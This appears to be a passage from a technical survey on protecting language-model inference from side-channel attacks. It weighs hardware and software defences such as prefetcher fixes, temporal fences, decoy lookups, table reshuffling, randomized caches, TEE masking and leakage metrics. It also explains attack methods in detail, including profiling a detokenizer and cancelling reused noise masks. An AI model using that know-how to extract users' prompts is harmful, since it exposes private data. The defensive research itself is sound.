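Apple and Intel recommend using these modes only while a program handles secrets. Sprengers and colleagues found that this leaves open three of the four ways a DMP can reach secret data. The examples in the table apply their categories to a prompt.

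| What the DMP examines | Example | Does turning it off during secret work help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data the program loads | The tokenizer reads the prompt | Yes |
| Neighbouring data in the same cache line | A public counter is stored beside the prompt | No |
| Data loaded after a wrong prediction | A loop over public data runs past its end into the prompt | No |
| Data that a prefetcher loaded | The prompt is stored just after a public array | No |

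In the last three cases, the processor reaches the prompt while the program is processing public data with the DMP back on. A prompt stays in memory for the whole conversation, so an inference program would have to keep the DMP off throughout. How much this would slow language models is unknown.

Sprengers and colleagues propose a hardware fix in which the programmer marks the memory that holds secrets and the data memory-dependent prefetcher (DMP) ignores it. They proved that a DMP with this change leaks no marked data, then built it into an open RISC-V processor. Programs ran 0.36 percent slower on average and 3.3 percent slower at worst, and the chip needed 0.5 percent more area. Combined with a strong hardware defence against Spectre, the fix would restore the full protection that constant-time code provides. No commercial processor is known to include it.

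Sharma and colleagues instead change how programs store secrets, so their method works on existing chips. A modified compiler splits each secret into 32-bit pieces and puts a fixed pattern before each, so that no 64-bit value in memory looks like a valid address. Sprengers and colleagues cite an overhead of 274 percent for this method. Sharma and colleagues tested it on a cryptographic library, which spends much of its time reading and writing secrets.

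The method might slow a tokenizer less, because token numbers already fit in 32 bits. Each number would take 8 bytes instead of 4, so a 1,000-token prompt would grow from 4 to 8 KB. The KV cache also contains information about the prompt, but doubling its size would be much harder to accept.

### Clearing the core between programs

Contracts and timing modes tell programmers which operations are safe. The operating system can also limit the damage from unsafe ones by clearing what a program leaves behind. *Time Protection* argues that operating systems should prevent timing leaks by default, just as they stop programs from reading each other's memory. Its design, implemented in the seL4 microkernel, gives each group of programs its own part of any cache shared between cores. The caches and predictors inside a core are too small to divide, so the kernel clears them whenever the core switches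 to another group.

The operating system can clear microarchitectural state only if the processor provides a way to do so. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) therefore proposed an instruction called the temporal fence. The operating system can choose when to issue it and which parts of the core to clear.

Clearing the cache between programs can itself leak information. If the previous program changed many cache lines, the processor needs longer to write them back to memory, and the next program could measure the delay. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) designed the fence so that switching programs takes the same time whatever ran before.

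Their processor was simple and executed instructions in order. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) extended the method to the OpenC910, a more complex core that executes instructions out of order, as laptop and server chips do. The extended method reduced performance by 1.0 percent and needed almost no extra hardware.

A rough calculation shows why the slowdown can be so small. A 48 KB L1 cache holds 768 lines. Even if the processor had to fetch them all from main memory one after another, at about 370 cycles each, refilling the cache would take 284,000 cycles, or just under 0.1 milliseconds at 3 GHz. At 100 switches a second, refilling would take up about 1 percent of the core's time.

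A temporal fence would stop an attacker who takes turns with a detokenizer on one core and inspects the L1 cache after each switch. Kalyanapu and colleagues' proposal to turn off Intel's matrix unit at every switch applies the same idea to a single component. A fence doesn't help against an SMT sibling, which runs at the same time as the victim, or against a hostile host, which could leave the fence out.

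No commercial laptop or server processor is known to have a complete temporal fence. x86 processors have commands that clear some parts of a core, such as the L1 data cache, but nobody appears to have shown that together they clear everything that can leak.

seL4's developers have proved that programs can't pass information through the kernel's stored data without permission, but that proof doesn't cover timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a similar proof for timing is possible if the hardware honours a suitable contract. By 2023, *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* had described time protection and its hardware mechanisms in a form that such a proof could use, but the proof itself didn't yet exist.

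### What this means for inference software

The existing guarantees are most useful for tokenizers, detokenizers and embedding scans. These are small pieces of code that mostly move and compare integers, much like cryptographic software. A programmer can write them with instructions on Intel's or Arm's list, and add speculation barriers where a branch could lead to a secret-dependent access. On Intel processors, the server's owner would also have to modify the kernel to turn on DOIT.

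The model's main arithmetic is a poor fit because it consists largely of floating-point operations, which many processors perform more slowly on numbers extremely close to zero. A single delay would be hard to notice among billions of operations. No published work appears to have measured whether the total delay varies enough to reveal anything about a prompt.

Inference libraries also contain several versions of each operation and choose between them at run time based on the processor and input size. Choosing by size alone reveals only the size, but SparSEEty showed that a version that skips zeros can reveal the text. Anyone checking the library against a contract would have to examine every version it might choose and the code that makes the choice.

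Even less is known about GPUs. Neither NVIDIA nor AMD appears to publish a list of GPU instructions with data-independent timing, and no published work appears to check a GPU against a contract. Turning off the performance counters, as NVIDIA's confidential mode does, makes timing harder to measure but doesn't guarantee data-independent timing. A dense model may well take the same time for every prompt of a given length, but customers would have to measure this themselves, and measure again whenever a new driver or library changed the code that runs on the GPU.

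## How much do noise and shuffling hide?

Obfuscation usually makes an attack on a language model slower and less accurate without stopping it. An attacker can compare several observations of the same text, and a language model can often reconstruct the text that the noise hides. Noise works best when a program adds it to the numbers in a computation and never reuses it.

| Method | What the program does | What an observer still learns |
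|---|---|---|
| Decoy accesses | Reads entries it doesn't need | A list of candidates, which shrinks when the text repeats |
| Shuffling | Moves entries to new places | Which token each access means, after profiling the new layout |
| Noise added to values | Hides the numbers it sends to other hardware | Timing and amount of work, and much of the data if the noise repeats |

### Random decoys

Adiletta and Sunar didn't test their suggestion of reading random embedding rows, and they warn that the extra reads would slow inference.

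Suppose the program reads 100 decoy rows, chosen uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000, with every real one. An attacker who sees all these reads has 101 candidates for each token, but most decoys make no sense in context. If 30 tokens could plausibly come next, the expected number of decoys among them is 100 × 30 / 128,000 ≈ 0.02. A language model could therefore pick out the real token nearly every time.

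Context helps the attacker less with a random secret such as an API key, but Adiletta and Sunar estimate that a list of 1,250 tokens contains every piece of a random key 83 percent of the time. On average, only one of the 100 decoys would be on that list, so the attacker would have about two candidates for each piece.

A second appearance of the key settles most of the remaining doubt. If the attacker lines up the two appearances, the expected number of decoys that recur by chance at a given position is

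100 × 100 / 128,000 ≈ 0.08.

In about 92 percent of cases, only the real token occurs both times. Keys often reappear, for example when a user asks the model to revise a script that contains one. Adiletta and Sunar's attack already uses this repetition by taking tokens off its watch list once it has found them and adding new ones.

Random decoys would do even less against an attacker who watches for a short list of tokens. If the list has 200 tokens, adding 100 decoys per real token causes an average of 100 × 200 / 128,000 ≈ 0.16 false hits per real token.

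Prompts would get better protection than replies, because prefill looks up all their tokens at nearly the same moment. A 200-token prompt would come with 20,000 decoys covering about 14 percent of the vocabulary. An attacker would have to see the same prompt about five times to reduce the false candidates to eight. However, Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker can guess much of a prompt's meaning from the reply alone.

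### Fixed and realistic decoys

If a program always reads the same decoys with the same token, an attacker learns nothing more when the token repeats. But if every token had its own set of decoys, the set would identify the token to anyone who had profiled it. The program therefore has to divide the vocabulary into fixed groups and read a whole group whenever it needs one member. An observer then learns only the token's group, however often the token appears.

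The next table shows the overhead this would add for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a machine that reads memory at 50 GB per second.

| Rows in each group | Number of groups | Data read per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no decoys) | 128,256 | 8 KB | 0.2 microseconds |
| 101 | about 1,270 | 0.8 MB | 17 microseconds |
| 2,004 | 64 | 16 MB | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 128,256 (full scan) | 1 | 1.05 GB | 21 milliseconds |

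Groups of 101 rows are fast to read but still leak too much. Weiss and colleagues could often recover the gist of a reply from just 64 groups, even though their readings contained errors. An observer who can tell 1,270 groups apart without error gets much more information. Even groups of 2,004 rows would leave the attacker with about as much information as Weiss and colleagues had.

The choice of tokens for each group matters too. If a group contains "diabetes", "carburettor" and "Tuesday", an observer can usually tell from context which word the user wrote. If it contains "diabetes", "asthma" and "insomnia", context helps less, but the observer learns that the conversation is about illness. A program could instead generate whole decoy sentences that fit the context, but it would need a second language model to write them and would have to reuse the same decoys whenever the user repeated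 something.

Nobody appears to have tested fixed or realistic decoys on a language model. They may not be worth using for a large model on a CPU, since a full scan hides the token completely and adds only about 7 percent to the time per token.

### Reshuffling the detokenizer's table

A program can keep moving its data in memory instead of adding reads. Weiss and colleagues consider this for the detokenizer's table. An attacker can profile each new layout, so the protection depends on how long profiling takes compared with the time between shuffles.

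Weiss and colleagues measured profiling on their laptop with Phi-3-mini. They first used 250 targeted queries, each making the model output ten chosen tokens several times. This took about six minutes, and the attack then succeeded on more than 55 percent of reply openings. The queries covered at most 2,500 of the model's 32,000 tokens, but common tokens make up most of any text.

Targeted queries would look strange in the server's log. Ordinary questions worked almost as well, with a success rate of about 53 percent, but the attacker needed about 7,650 of them, which took roughly three hours. Unlimited profiling raised the success rate only to 57.5 percent.

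The table shows how much profiling fits between two shuffles at these speeds.

| Time between shuffles | Targeted queries | Ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | All 250, in the first six minutes | About 2,550 of 7,650 |
| Five minutes | About 208 of 250 | About 210 of 7,650 |

Hourly reshuffling protects very little against targeted queries. The attacker's profile isn't ready for the first six minutes after a reshuffle, but the attacker can record traces of replies during that time and decode them later, so nearly the whole hour remains exposed.

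Reshuffling every five minutes makes ordinary questions almost useless for profiling. Targeted queries would still cover about 2,080 common tokens before each shuffle, so the success rate would probably fall only a little. However, the attacker would have to send about 60,000 queries a day, keeping the model busy almost constantly, and the owner would probably notice. Reshuffling sooner after a burst of queries would be a form of adaptive obfuscation.

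Frequent shuffles also add to the attacker's work after the recording. Weiss and colleagues trained their reconstruction models on traces from one layout, which took up to six hours for reply openings and four days for the rest. Repeating this for 24 layouts a day would occupy 6 GPUs full-time for the openings and 96 for the rest. The attacker could reduce this by decoding only the most interesting hours, or perhaps by training one model on many simulated layouts.

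Shuffling is fast. With 32-byte entries, Llama 3's table takes about 4 MB. Even if moving each entry required two slow accesses to main memory, the whole shuffle would take about 30 milliseconds. A program could therefore reshuffle before every reply, and the attacker would have to profile the layout while the victim's reply was still being streamed. Moving entries after every lookup, the idea behind oblivious RAM, goes further.

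After a shuffle, the program also has to find each entry's new position. Reading the position from an ordinary index would leak the token, but the program could calculate it, as Lee and colleagues' tokenizer does.

Shuffling doesn't help if the attacker can read the data. A program that shares the model file can match each shuffled embedding row to its token by comparing the rows with a public copy of the model.

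Restarting the program also changes the layout of the detokenizer's table. Weiss and colleagues point out that frequent restarts make the model less responsive, because it has to reload each time, and that an attacker can profile each new process.

### How much noise the attack tolerates

Weiss and colleagues also tested their attack with worse measurements. They deleted or replaced some of the group numbers that their language model turns into text, or inserted false ones. With 15 percent of the numbers corrupted, the success rate on openings fell from 57.5 percent to about 30 percent. About 10 percent of reconstructions still had a cosine similarity of at least 90 percent.

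An opening has 32 tokens, so at this noise level it contains about five errors on average. Only about one opening in 180 would have none. The attack therefore succeeded mostly on openings with errors, because the language model could work around them.

The test probably overstates the protection, because the language model was trained only on clean traces. An attacker who knew about the noise could add similar errors to the training data.

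A program could produce more than 15 percent noise by sending the detokenizer fake tokens between the real ones. The fake lookups would take little time, but their timing would have to match that of real decoding. Otherwise an attacker could use it to filter them out, as Gao and colleagues did with false hits.

### Randomized caches

Hardware designers have built shuffling into the cache. Prime+Probe relies on an eviction set, which is a group of the attacker's addresses that fill the same cache set as the victim's data. In an ordinary cache, these addresses are easy to find because the set depends directly on the address. CEASER, an early randomized design, encrypts the address with a secret key and uses the result to choose the set.

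Attackers don't need the key, since they can find an eviction set by trial and error. *MIRAGE* (2020) explains that, in the search known when CEASER appeared, the number of accesses grew with the square of the number of addresses tested. CEASER changed its key regularly so that this search couldn't finish in time. Researchers then found searches in which the number of accesses grows only in direct proportion to the number of addresses. For 10,000 addresses, this cuts the search from roughly 100 million accesses to tens of thousands.

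CEASER then had to change its key more often, which increased its overhead, according to *CacheFX* (2022). A new key gives almost every line a new place, so the cache has to move its contents. Moving too many lines pushes out other data and slows programs down (*New Attacks and Defenses for Randomized Caches*, 2019), so CEASER moves one set at a time. The cache uses both keys during the change (*Randomized Last-Level Caches Are Still Vulnerable to Cache Side-Channel Attacks*, 2020). If it can't find a line with the old key, it tries the new one.

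Later designs made eviction sets harder to find or less useful.

| Design | How it places data | What got past it, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| CEASER | One secret key chooses the set | Faster searches for eviction sets |
| CEASER-S | Two parts of the cache, each with its own key | Faster searches adapted to this design |
| ScatterCache | A different set in each way of the cache | Faster searches based on probability |
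| MIRAGE | Discards a random line from the whole cache | Attacks on cache occupancy |
| SassCache | Like ScatterCache, but each group of programs can reach only part of the cache | Less usable cache for each group |

In a cache occupancy attack, the attacker fills much of the cache with data and measures how much of that data the victim pushes out, so the attack doesn't need an eviction set. *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* (Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues, 2023) used this method to recover a full AES key from a simulated randomized cache. Designers had mostly ignored such attacks, and MIRAGE's threat model excludes them. SassCache is the exception among the five designs, because it limits how much of the cache an attacker can fill.

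Occupancy probably reveals little about the text a dense language model processes, but it could reveal more for a model that skips neurons or uses only some of its experts.

#### Speed and chip area

Until recently, most estimates of these designs' overhead came from simulations. In *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026) built four of the designs into a complete RISC-V processor on a programmable chip. ScatterCache reduced the whole processor's maximum clock speed by 1 percent, SassCache by 5 percent, CEASER-S by 18 percent and MIRAGE by 35 percent.

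CEASER-S and MIRAGE lost clock speed mainly to steps other than encryption. CEASER-S had to check constantly whether a request involved a line that was being moved, and MIRAGE needed extra reads and writes to choose a line to discard. Wang and colleagues redesigned the slow parts and cut the loss to 10 percent or less, but some cache accesses then took longer or had to wait.

Programs completed up to 5 percent fewer instructions per clock cycle in one standard set of benchmarks and up to 11 percent fewer in a graph-analysis set. Most of this loss came from the extra time needed to calculate each line's position. None of the benchmarks was a language model. On a custom chip, the designs would need 1 to 14 percent more area.

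#### Which text attacks would they stop?

All these designs protect the last-level cache, so none would stop Weiss and colleagues' attack on the L1 cache. They could hinder attacks like the one by Xu and colleagues on the cache that the CPU and GPU share in Apple's M1.

Flush+Reload on embedding rows is a different problem because it needs no eviction set. CEASER doesn't account for which program an address belongs to, so the attacker and victim would still share a cached line. ScatterCache includes the program's identity in its calculation, which prevents Flush+Reload according to *Evaluation of Cache Attacks on Arm Processors and Secure Caches* (2021). Consumer systems generally don't use randomized caches, according to Weiss and colleagues, so laptop owners can't simply turn on such a defence.

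### Noise that repeats

Decoys and shuffling are meant to hide which addresses a program reads. Noise can also hide the numbers the program processes. This is useful when a model runs partly in a TEE and partly on a faster GPU that its owner could spy on.

Let *x* be a vector that the model has to multiply by a weight matrix *W*. The TEE adds a random vector *m*, called a mask, and sends *x* + *m* to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the masked vector by *W* and returns the result, and the TEE removes the effect of the mask:

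(*x* + *m*)*W* − *mW* = *xW*.

The GPU never receives *x*. But the TEE needs *mW*, and calculating it takes as much work as calculating *xW* directly. Some designs therefore prepare a few masks and their products with *W* in advance, then make each new mask by adding the prepared masks together in random proportions.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this shortcut is unsafe. For example, suppose the TEE has prepared only the mask (1, 2, 3) and multiplies it by a new random number each time. In every masked vector, the noise in the second position is exactly twice the noise in the first, so an observer can cancel the noise by doubling the first number and subtracting the second.

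With ten prepared masks, the observer needs a few more samples but can do the same. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each masked vector has 14,336 numbers, but the noise can vary in only ten independent directions, which leaves 14,326 directions without noise.

Saini and colleagues used this to attack a design that protects a company's secret weights on a customer's device. In simulations, they recovered the secret ordering of one layer's weights in about 6 minutes for that model and about 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion parameters. They also defeated a related method that hides test calculations among real ones to catch a GPU that returns false results.

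Using more masks, or a random subset of them each time, only made the attack take longer. Fresh noise would have stopped it but made inference 37 to 55 times slower. In one test, the first token took 187 seconds instead of 3.6.

Saini and colleagues recovered weights but didn't try to read prompts. A service that protected prompts with reused masks would probably have the same weakness, because the observer could remove the noise from almost all of each vector.

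### SpliTEE: using each mask once

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) also prepares masks in advance but uses each one only once. Its TEE is an Intel TDX virtual machine, and the paper assumes that the GPU's owner tries to read the prompt but performs the calculations correctly.

They choose the amount of noise with differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a result reveals about any one piece of the input. For each operation, they calculate the largest change Δ that replacing one token could cause in the vector. The noise has a standard deviation of Δ / *ε*, so a smaller *ε* means more noise.

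Removing the mask would restore the right answer in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so very large masks leave noticeable errors. Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared 100 replies from a protected Llama-3.2-3B with those of the unprotected model.

| *ε* | Identical replies | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√(prompt length), about 0.08 | 10% | 95.6% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 99.4% |
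| 1 | 84% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

To test privacy, researchers trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the vectors sent to the GPU. Without masks, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 80 percent to the real prompts. With masks at *ε* = 1, this fell to about 5 percent, even though the attacking model had trained on noisy examples. These reconstructions shared fewer tokens with the real prompts than two unrelated prompts typically shared. Asking GPT-5.4 to repair the text didn't help. Reconstruction still failed at *ε* = 1,000 but worked at 2,500.

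These tests are better evidence than the formal guarantee. For one token in one operation, *ε* = 1 means that an observer trying to tell two possible tokens apart would be wrong at least 31 percent of the time, if both kinds of mistake were equally common. But the model sends data to the GPU for 169 operations, and with a separate mask for each, the combined *ε* is √169 = 13, which would allow an error rate below one in a billion. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover all the operations combined, because that would require an overwhelming amount of noise. The guarantee assumes the worst possible inputs, so actual privacy may be much better, but a stronger attack than theirs could still succeed.

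#### Speed and storage

SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU on average, compared with 14 times for running the whole model in the TDX virtual machine. With another model, Qwen3-4B, it cut the time for 800 tokens from about 83 to 36 seconds.

These times don't include preparing the masks. The TEE has to multiply every mask by the weights beforehand, which is much of the work it later hands to the GPU. It can do this in large batches while the server is idle, but a server that is busy all day could run out of masks.

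The masks also take up a lot of space. For Llama-3.2-3B, the prepared results for just three of the seven types of operation come to about 2.3 MB per token, or 2.3 GB for a 1,000-token reply. Batan Arachchige and colleagues suggest encrypting unused masks and keeping them on disk.

A confidential GPU is a faster option for customers who can rent one, since confidential mode slows inference only slightly. SpliTEE is more useful when only ordinary GPUs are available. Its threat model excludes side channels, and its masks don't change which addresses the tokenizer reads inside the virtual machine, so a hostile host could still use TDXRay to recover the prompt before SpliTEE applies the first mask.

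## Can obfuscation adapt to an attacker, and how is the remaining leak measured?

Obfuscation can adapt while a program runs, and researchers have built systems that do this for power use, program code and cache partitions. They tested these systems on standard benchmarks and cryptographic software. Nobody appears to have tested them on a language model, or built a language-model server that raises its protection when it suspects an attack. Adapting also creates a new risk, because an attacker may be able to observe how the defence reacts to the text the model processes.

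### What can change, and what should trigger it

A program could reshuffle its tables more often, add more noise, take a larger share of the cache or switch to slower, safer code. The table gives example triggers for each change.

| What changes | Trigger that reveals little | Trigger that can leak the text |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of a table | A fixed number of lookups | A sensitive word in the prompt |
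| Amount of noise | A random schedule | How hard the program is working |
| Size of a cache partition | Which model the server has loaded | How much cache the current prompt needs |
| Slower safe mode | The customer's choice for the whole session | The topic of the prompt |

The oblivious tokenizer by Lee and colleagues is probably the closest thing to an adaptive defence yet tested on language models. It switches to a freshly shuffled table after a fixed number of lookups, so it reshuffles more often when the server is busy but doesn't respond to attacks.

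Obfuscation should keep changing because attackers can undo a fixed arrangement. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) notes that rearranging a model's weights or activations once is fast, but that an attacker who knows the model can reverse it by comparing several runs.

### When the reaction becomes the signal

Suppose a server normally uses a fast tokenizer and switches to a slow, oblivious one whenever a prompt mentions an illness. An attacker can no longer read the words of medical prompts, but the delay reveals which prompts are medical. If 10 percent of prompts are medical, a slow response raises the attacker's estimate of the probability that the prompt is medical from 10 percent to nearly 100.

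*Untangle* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) shows that resizing a cache partition can leak in the same way. In one example, a program reads a 4 MB array only if a secret bit is 1. Reading the array increases the program's need for cache, so the system enlarges its partition. Another program can measure that its own partition has shrunk, which reveals the bit.

Reading the array every time doesn't fully solve the problem. In a second example, the program always reads the array but first waits a millisecond if the bit is 1. The partition grows in both cases, but the timing still reveals the bit.

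### Untangle: limiting what a resize reveals

Zhao and colleagues divide the leak into what the system does and when it does it. They measure both with entropy, written *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If *S* is the sequence of resizing actions and *T* is their timing, the total leak is

*H*(*S*) + *H*(*T* given *S*).

For example, suppose a partition grows in half of all runs and stays the same in the rest. The choice of action leaks 1 bit. If the growth can happen at either of two equally likely times, the timing leaks another bit, but only in half the runs, so it adds 0.5 bits on average, for a total of 1.5 bits.

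Untangle removes the first part of the leak by ignoring secret-dependent work when it chooses a partition's size. It also checks the size after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so delays can't change the decision. The programmer or an analysis tool has to mark the secret-dependent instructions beforehand.

The timing of each resize can still leak information. Untangle therefore waits at least a millisecond between checks and delays each resize by a random time of up to a millisecond. It then calculates the most information a program could deliberately send through the remaining timing differences, which is an upper limit on what an ordinary program can leak by accident.

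Zhao and colleagues simulated an eight-core processor running standard benchmarks together with OpenSSL. A conventional system with nine possible partition sizes could leak up to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits at each check. With Untangle, the average was 0.4 to 1.0 bits, depending on the mix of programs. Over a whole run, the average total per workload was 638 to 1,084 bits with the conventional system and 39 to 96 bits with Untangle. Both systems ran 11 to 14 percent faster than one with fixed, equal partitions.

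The user can also set a leakage budget. Untangle adds up the possible leak over repeated runs and stops resizing once the total reaches the budget. An attacker can use up the budget quickly by competing for cache space, which forces the victim's partition to change at every check. This raises the possible leak to 3.8 bits per check, more than the conventional system's 3.2. A budget of 100 bits would last only 26 checks, which could take as little as 26 milliseconds. After that the partition leaks nothing more, but the program may be left with too little cache.

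Untangle would suit dense language models better than models that skip neurons or choose among experts. A dense model reads the same weights for every prompt, so only a few parts, such as the tokenizer and embedding lookup, would need marking. In the other models, most memory accesses depend on the text. If Untangle ignored them all, it would have little left to base its decisions on.

A server may not need to keep resizing its cache partitions. *Citadel* (2023) compared ways of dividing a 1 MB cache for a cryptographic program. Equal partitions slowed the program by 67.8 percent, but partitions sized to fit each program's needs slowed it by only 0.08 percent. Changing the sizes took about 500,000 processor cycles, mostly to flush the cache. An operator who knows which model a server will run could choose a suitable size at start-up and keep it, so the size would reveal nothing about later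 prompts.

### Maya: giving power use a false shape

*Maya* (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2021) applies adaptive obfuscation to a computer's power use by choosing a false pattern and making the computer follow it. Every 20 milliseconds, it measures the power and adjusts the processor's speed, the amount of forced idle time and a "balloon" program that does useless calculations.

A defence that tries to keep total power constant can react only after the program's power has changed. Suppose the target is 25 watts and the program draws 15, so the defence adds 10. If the program then rises to 20 watts, the total rises to 30 before the defence can respond, exposing the 5-watt change it was meant to hide.

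An attacker can average out random noise by recording many runs. Maya's power target combines a wave with random noise and keeps changing the properties of both, which produces false peaks and phases that look like real activity. A controller that takes past errors into account keeps the actual power close to the target.

Pothukuchi and colleagues let the attacker train a classifier on recordings from the defended computer. The table shows how often it was right.

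| What the attacker tried to identify | Guessing | Random changes | Constant target | Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 11 programs was running | 9% | 94% | 62% | 14% |
| Which of 4 videos was being encoded | 25% | 72% | 90% | 24% |
| Which of 7 web pages was open | 14% | 51% | 40% | 10% |

Constant power protected the videos less well than random changes, because brief peaks stood out against the flat background. Maya's 14 percent score for programs probably reflects little leakage, because a classifier trained only on the false targets, which had nothing to do with the programs, scored 12 percent.

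Programs took 47 percent longer with Maya but used about the same total energy because the computer drew less power. That slowdown would be a serious drawback for a language-model service. Pothukuchi and colleagues suggest turning Maya on only for sensitive parts of a program, but switching it on could reveal that something sensitive has begun.

Maya might help against attacks like the one by Fu and colleagues, who inferred users' ages from a GPU's power readings, but someone would first have to build a version that controls a GPU. That version might also have to react faster, because a model that produces 100 tokens per second generates two in each of Maya's 20-millisecond intervals. Attackers who sampled every 2 milliseconds did no better against Maya, but the programs in that test had patterns lasting much longer than a token. Maya does not hide which cache lines or memory pages a program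 uses.

### Obelix: moving code as well as data

Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues (2025), in *Obelix*, avoid the problem of leaky triggers by moving things all the time. Obelix protects programs inside a TEE from a hostile host. It cuts a program into small blocks and stores them in an oblivious RAM, with the program's data in a second one. To run a block, it does the following:

1. It fetches the block without revealing which one it wanted, and copies it to a temporary area.
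2. It runs the block, fetching data through the second oblivious RAM. If the block needs no data at that point, Obelix fetches dummy data.
3. It fetches the next block and copies it to a different address.

Obelix gives every block the same length and the same order of instruction types, adding dummy instructions where necessary. Changing a block's address prevents the host from recognizing the block by its ciphertext. Obelix also stores a counter beside each piece of data and increases it at every write, so the ciphertext changes even if the data doesn't.

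This protection makes programs much slower. In the strongest version, a small arithmetic program took 171 times as long as normal. Base64 encoding, which converts data into text, took 541 times as long, and AES encryption took 1,607 times as long. A key exchange that normally takes 0.9 milliseconds took about 78 seconds, or 88,852 times as long.

Much of this effort goes into hiding which code is running. That's valuable for a company with a secret algorithm, but most tokenizers are public. An oblivious tokenizer, like the one by Lee and colleagues, protects the text with far less delay. The Obelix paper suggests using its defence for medium-sized programs that run only occasionally, such as licence checks.

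### Can a server detect an attack first?

A server could use the slow protection only when it detects an attack. It might check for unusual numbers of cache misses in its performance counters, or for unusual exits, which are switches from a virtual machine to the host. A page fault caused by the host triggers an exit.

Exits are also a normal part of running a virtual machine. In Castes and Baumann's early tests, an ordinary benchmark caused tens of thousands of calls to the host, so a monitor would have to recognize an abnormal pattern among many harmless events.

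Even a monitor that is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time raises about 86 false alarms a day if it checks once a second. If each alarm turns on a slow mode for a minute, the server spends about 6 percent of the day in that mode. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to slow the service down. If long prompts cause more cache misses, the alarms may also reveal when someone sends a long prompt.

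Some attacks leave little to detect. Jo and colleagues designed SparSEEty to cause few page faults. Wichelmann and colleagues note that a host can monitor an SGX program's page tables through the cache without blocking any pages. Reading a power sensor barely disturbs the victim.

Hardware can sometimes detect interference more directly. Cloak, a defence described in *Efficiently Hardening SGX Enclaves against Memory Access Pattern Attacks* (2022), uses transactional memory, a feature of some Intel processors. The program runs in short transactions, and unexpected cache misses reveal a possible attack. But all the data that could leak has to fit in the processor's L1 data cache, and Llama 3's detokenizer table is far too large.

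Detection may also come too late. The TDXRay attack can record the tokenizing of a short prompt in a fraction of a second, so a monitor that checks once a second would often detect the attack only after the host had finished recording.

Detection looks more useful against profiling, which takes longer. A server that detected the unusual queries Weiss and colleagues used to profile a detokenizer could reshuffle the table, and a false alarm would do very little harm. But if a safe mode is fast enough that frequent false alarms are acceptable, it is simplest to leave it on all the time. No published study appears to report how well any of this works on a language-model server.

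### Measuring what still leaks

Obfuscation rarely removes a leak completely, so researchers need to measure what remains. Suppose a prompt is about either diabetes or insomnia, and an attacker's reading indicates the right topic 75 percent of the time. Different measures give different numbers for this leak.

| Measure | What it expresses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | How often this attacker is right | 75% |
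| Mutual information | Average information gained per reading | 0.19 bits if both topics are equally common, 0.07 if one makes up 10% of prompts |
| Channel capacity | The highest mutual information for any mix of topics | 0.19 bits |
| Maximal leakage | How much the reading can improve the best guess | 0.58 bits, or 1.5 times the success of a blind guess |

Attack accuracy is the easiest measure to understand, but it shows only what one attacker achieved, and a better attacker may extract more from the same readings. The other three measures don't depend on how well the attacker interprets the readings, but they require an accurate description of what the attacker can observe.

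Mutual information is an average, so it can understate a rare but serious leak. A random API key of 32 hexadecimal digits contains 128 bits. If a defence reveals the whole key in one run out of 100 and nothing otherwise, the mutual information is only 1.28 bits. A defence that reveals about one bit of every key has similar mutual information but is nearly harmless. Maximal leakage distinguishes the two defences. It is about 121 bits for the first, because the attacker's chance of guessing the key rises from 1 in 2^128 to about 1 in 100.

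An attacker can also improve accuracy by repeating observations. If the attacker in the example takes five independent readings of the same prompt and goes with the majority, the result is right 90 percent of the time, rising to 98 percent with 15 readings. A test that allows only one reading could therefore make a weak defence look strong. This is why Untangle's budget covers all of a program's runs together.

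### Metior: comparing obfuscating defences

Deutsch, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Metior*, developed a general way to compare defences using maximal leakage. They list the victim's possible patterns of access *x*, choose an attack strategy, and simulate the defence many times to estimate the probability of each observation *y*. The leak in bits is then

log₂ Σ*ᵧ* max*ₓ* Pr(*y* given *x*).

Each observation has a probability under the pattern that makes it most likely. The leak is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. If every pattern produces the same observations with the same probabilities, the sum is 1 and the leak is zero.

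Some earlier measures used the correlation between the victim's activity and the attacker's observations, but correlation can miss a leak. Suppose a victim makes one, two or three memory accesses with equal probability, and the attacker sees a high reading for one or three and a low reading for two. The correlation is zero, but an attacker who sees a low reading knows that the victim made exactly two accesses.

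Deutsch and colleagues applied Metior to three defences. The first was a cache that discards lines at random, used to protect AES. The victim used between 15 and 26 cache lines, and the attacker tried to work out how many. The best attack leaked 1.03 bits, which roughly doubles the chance of guessing correctly among the 12 possible answers, from about 8 to 17 percent. The attacker did best by filling 1,319 of the cache's 2,048 lines. Trying to fill more made the attack worse, because the attacker's own lines began to displace one another.

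The second was CEASER-S, a randomized cache. Metior showed that, in one configuration, finding addresses that collide with the victim's leaked almost no more than measuring how much of the cache the victim filled. A designer who concentrated on preventing collisions would therefore have missed most of the leak. Researchers had assumed that the main attack worked by finding such addresses.

The third was Camouflage, which delays memory requests and adds fake ones so that the gaps between them follow a fixed distribution. An earlier evaluation compared the distributions before and after but ignored the order of the gaps. A gap of 100 cycles followed by one of 200 has the same distribution as the reverse, so the evaluation couldn't detect a leak through the order, which an attacker could see. Metior found settings in which relaxing the defence slightly leaked a significant amount of information.

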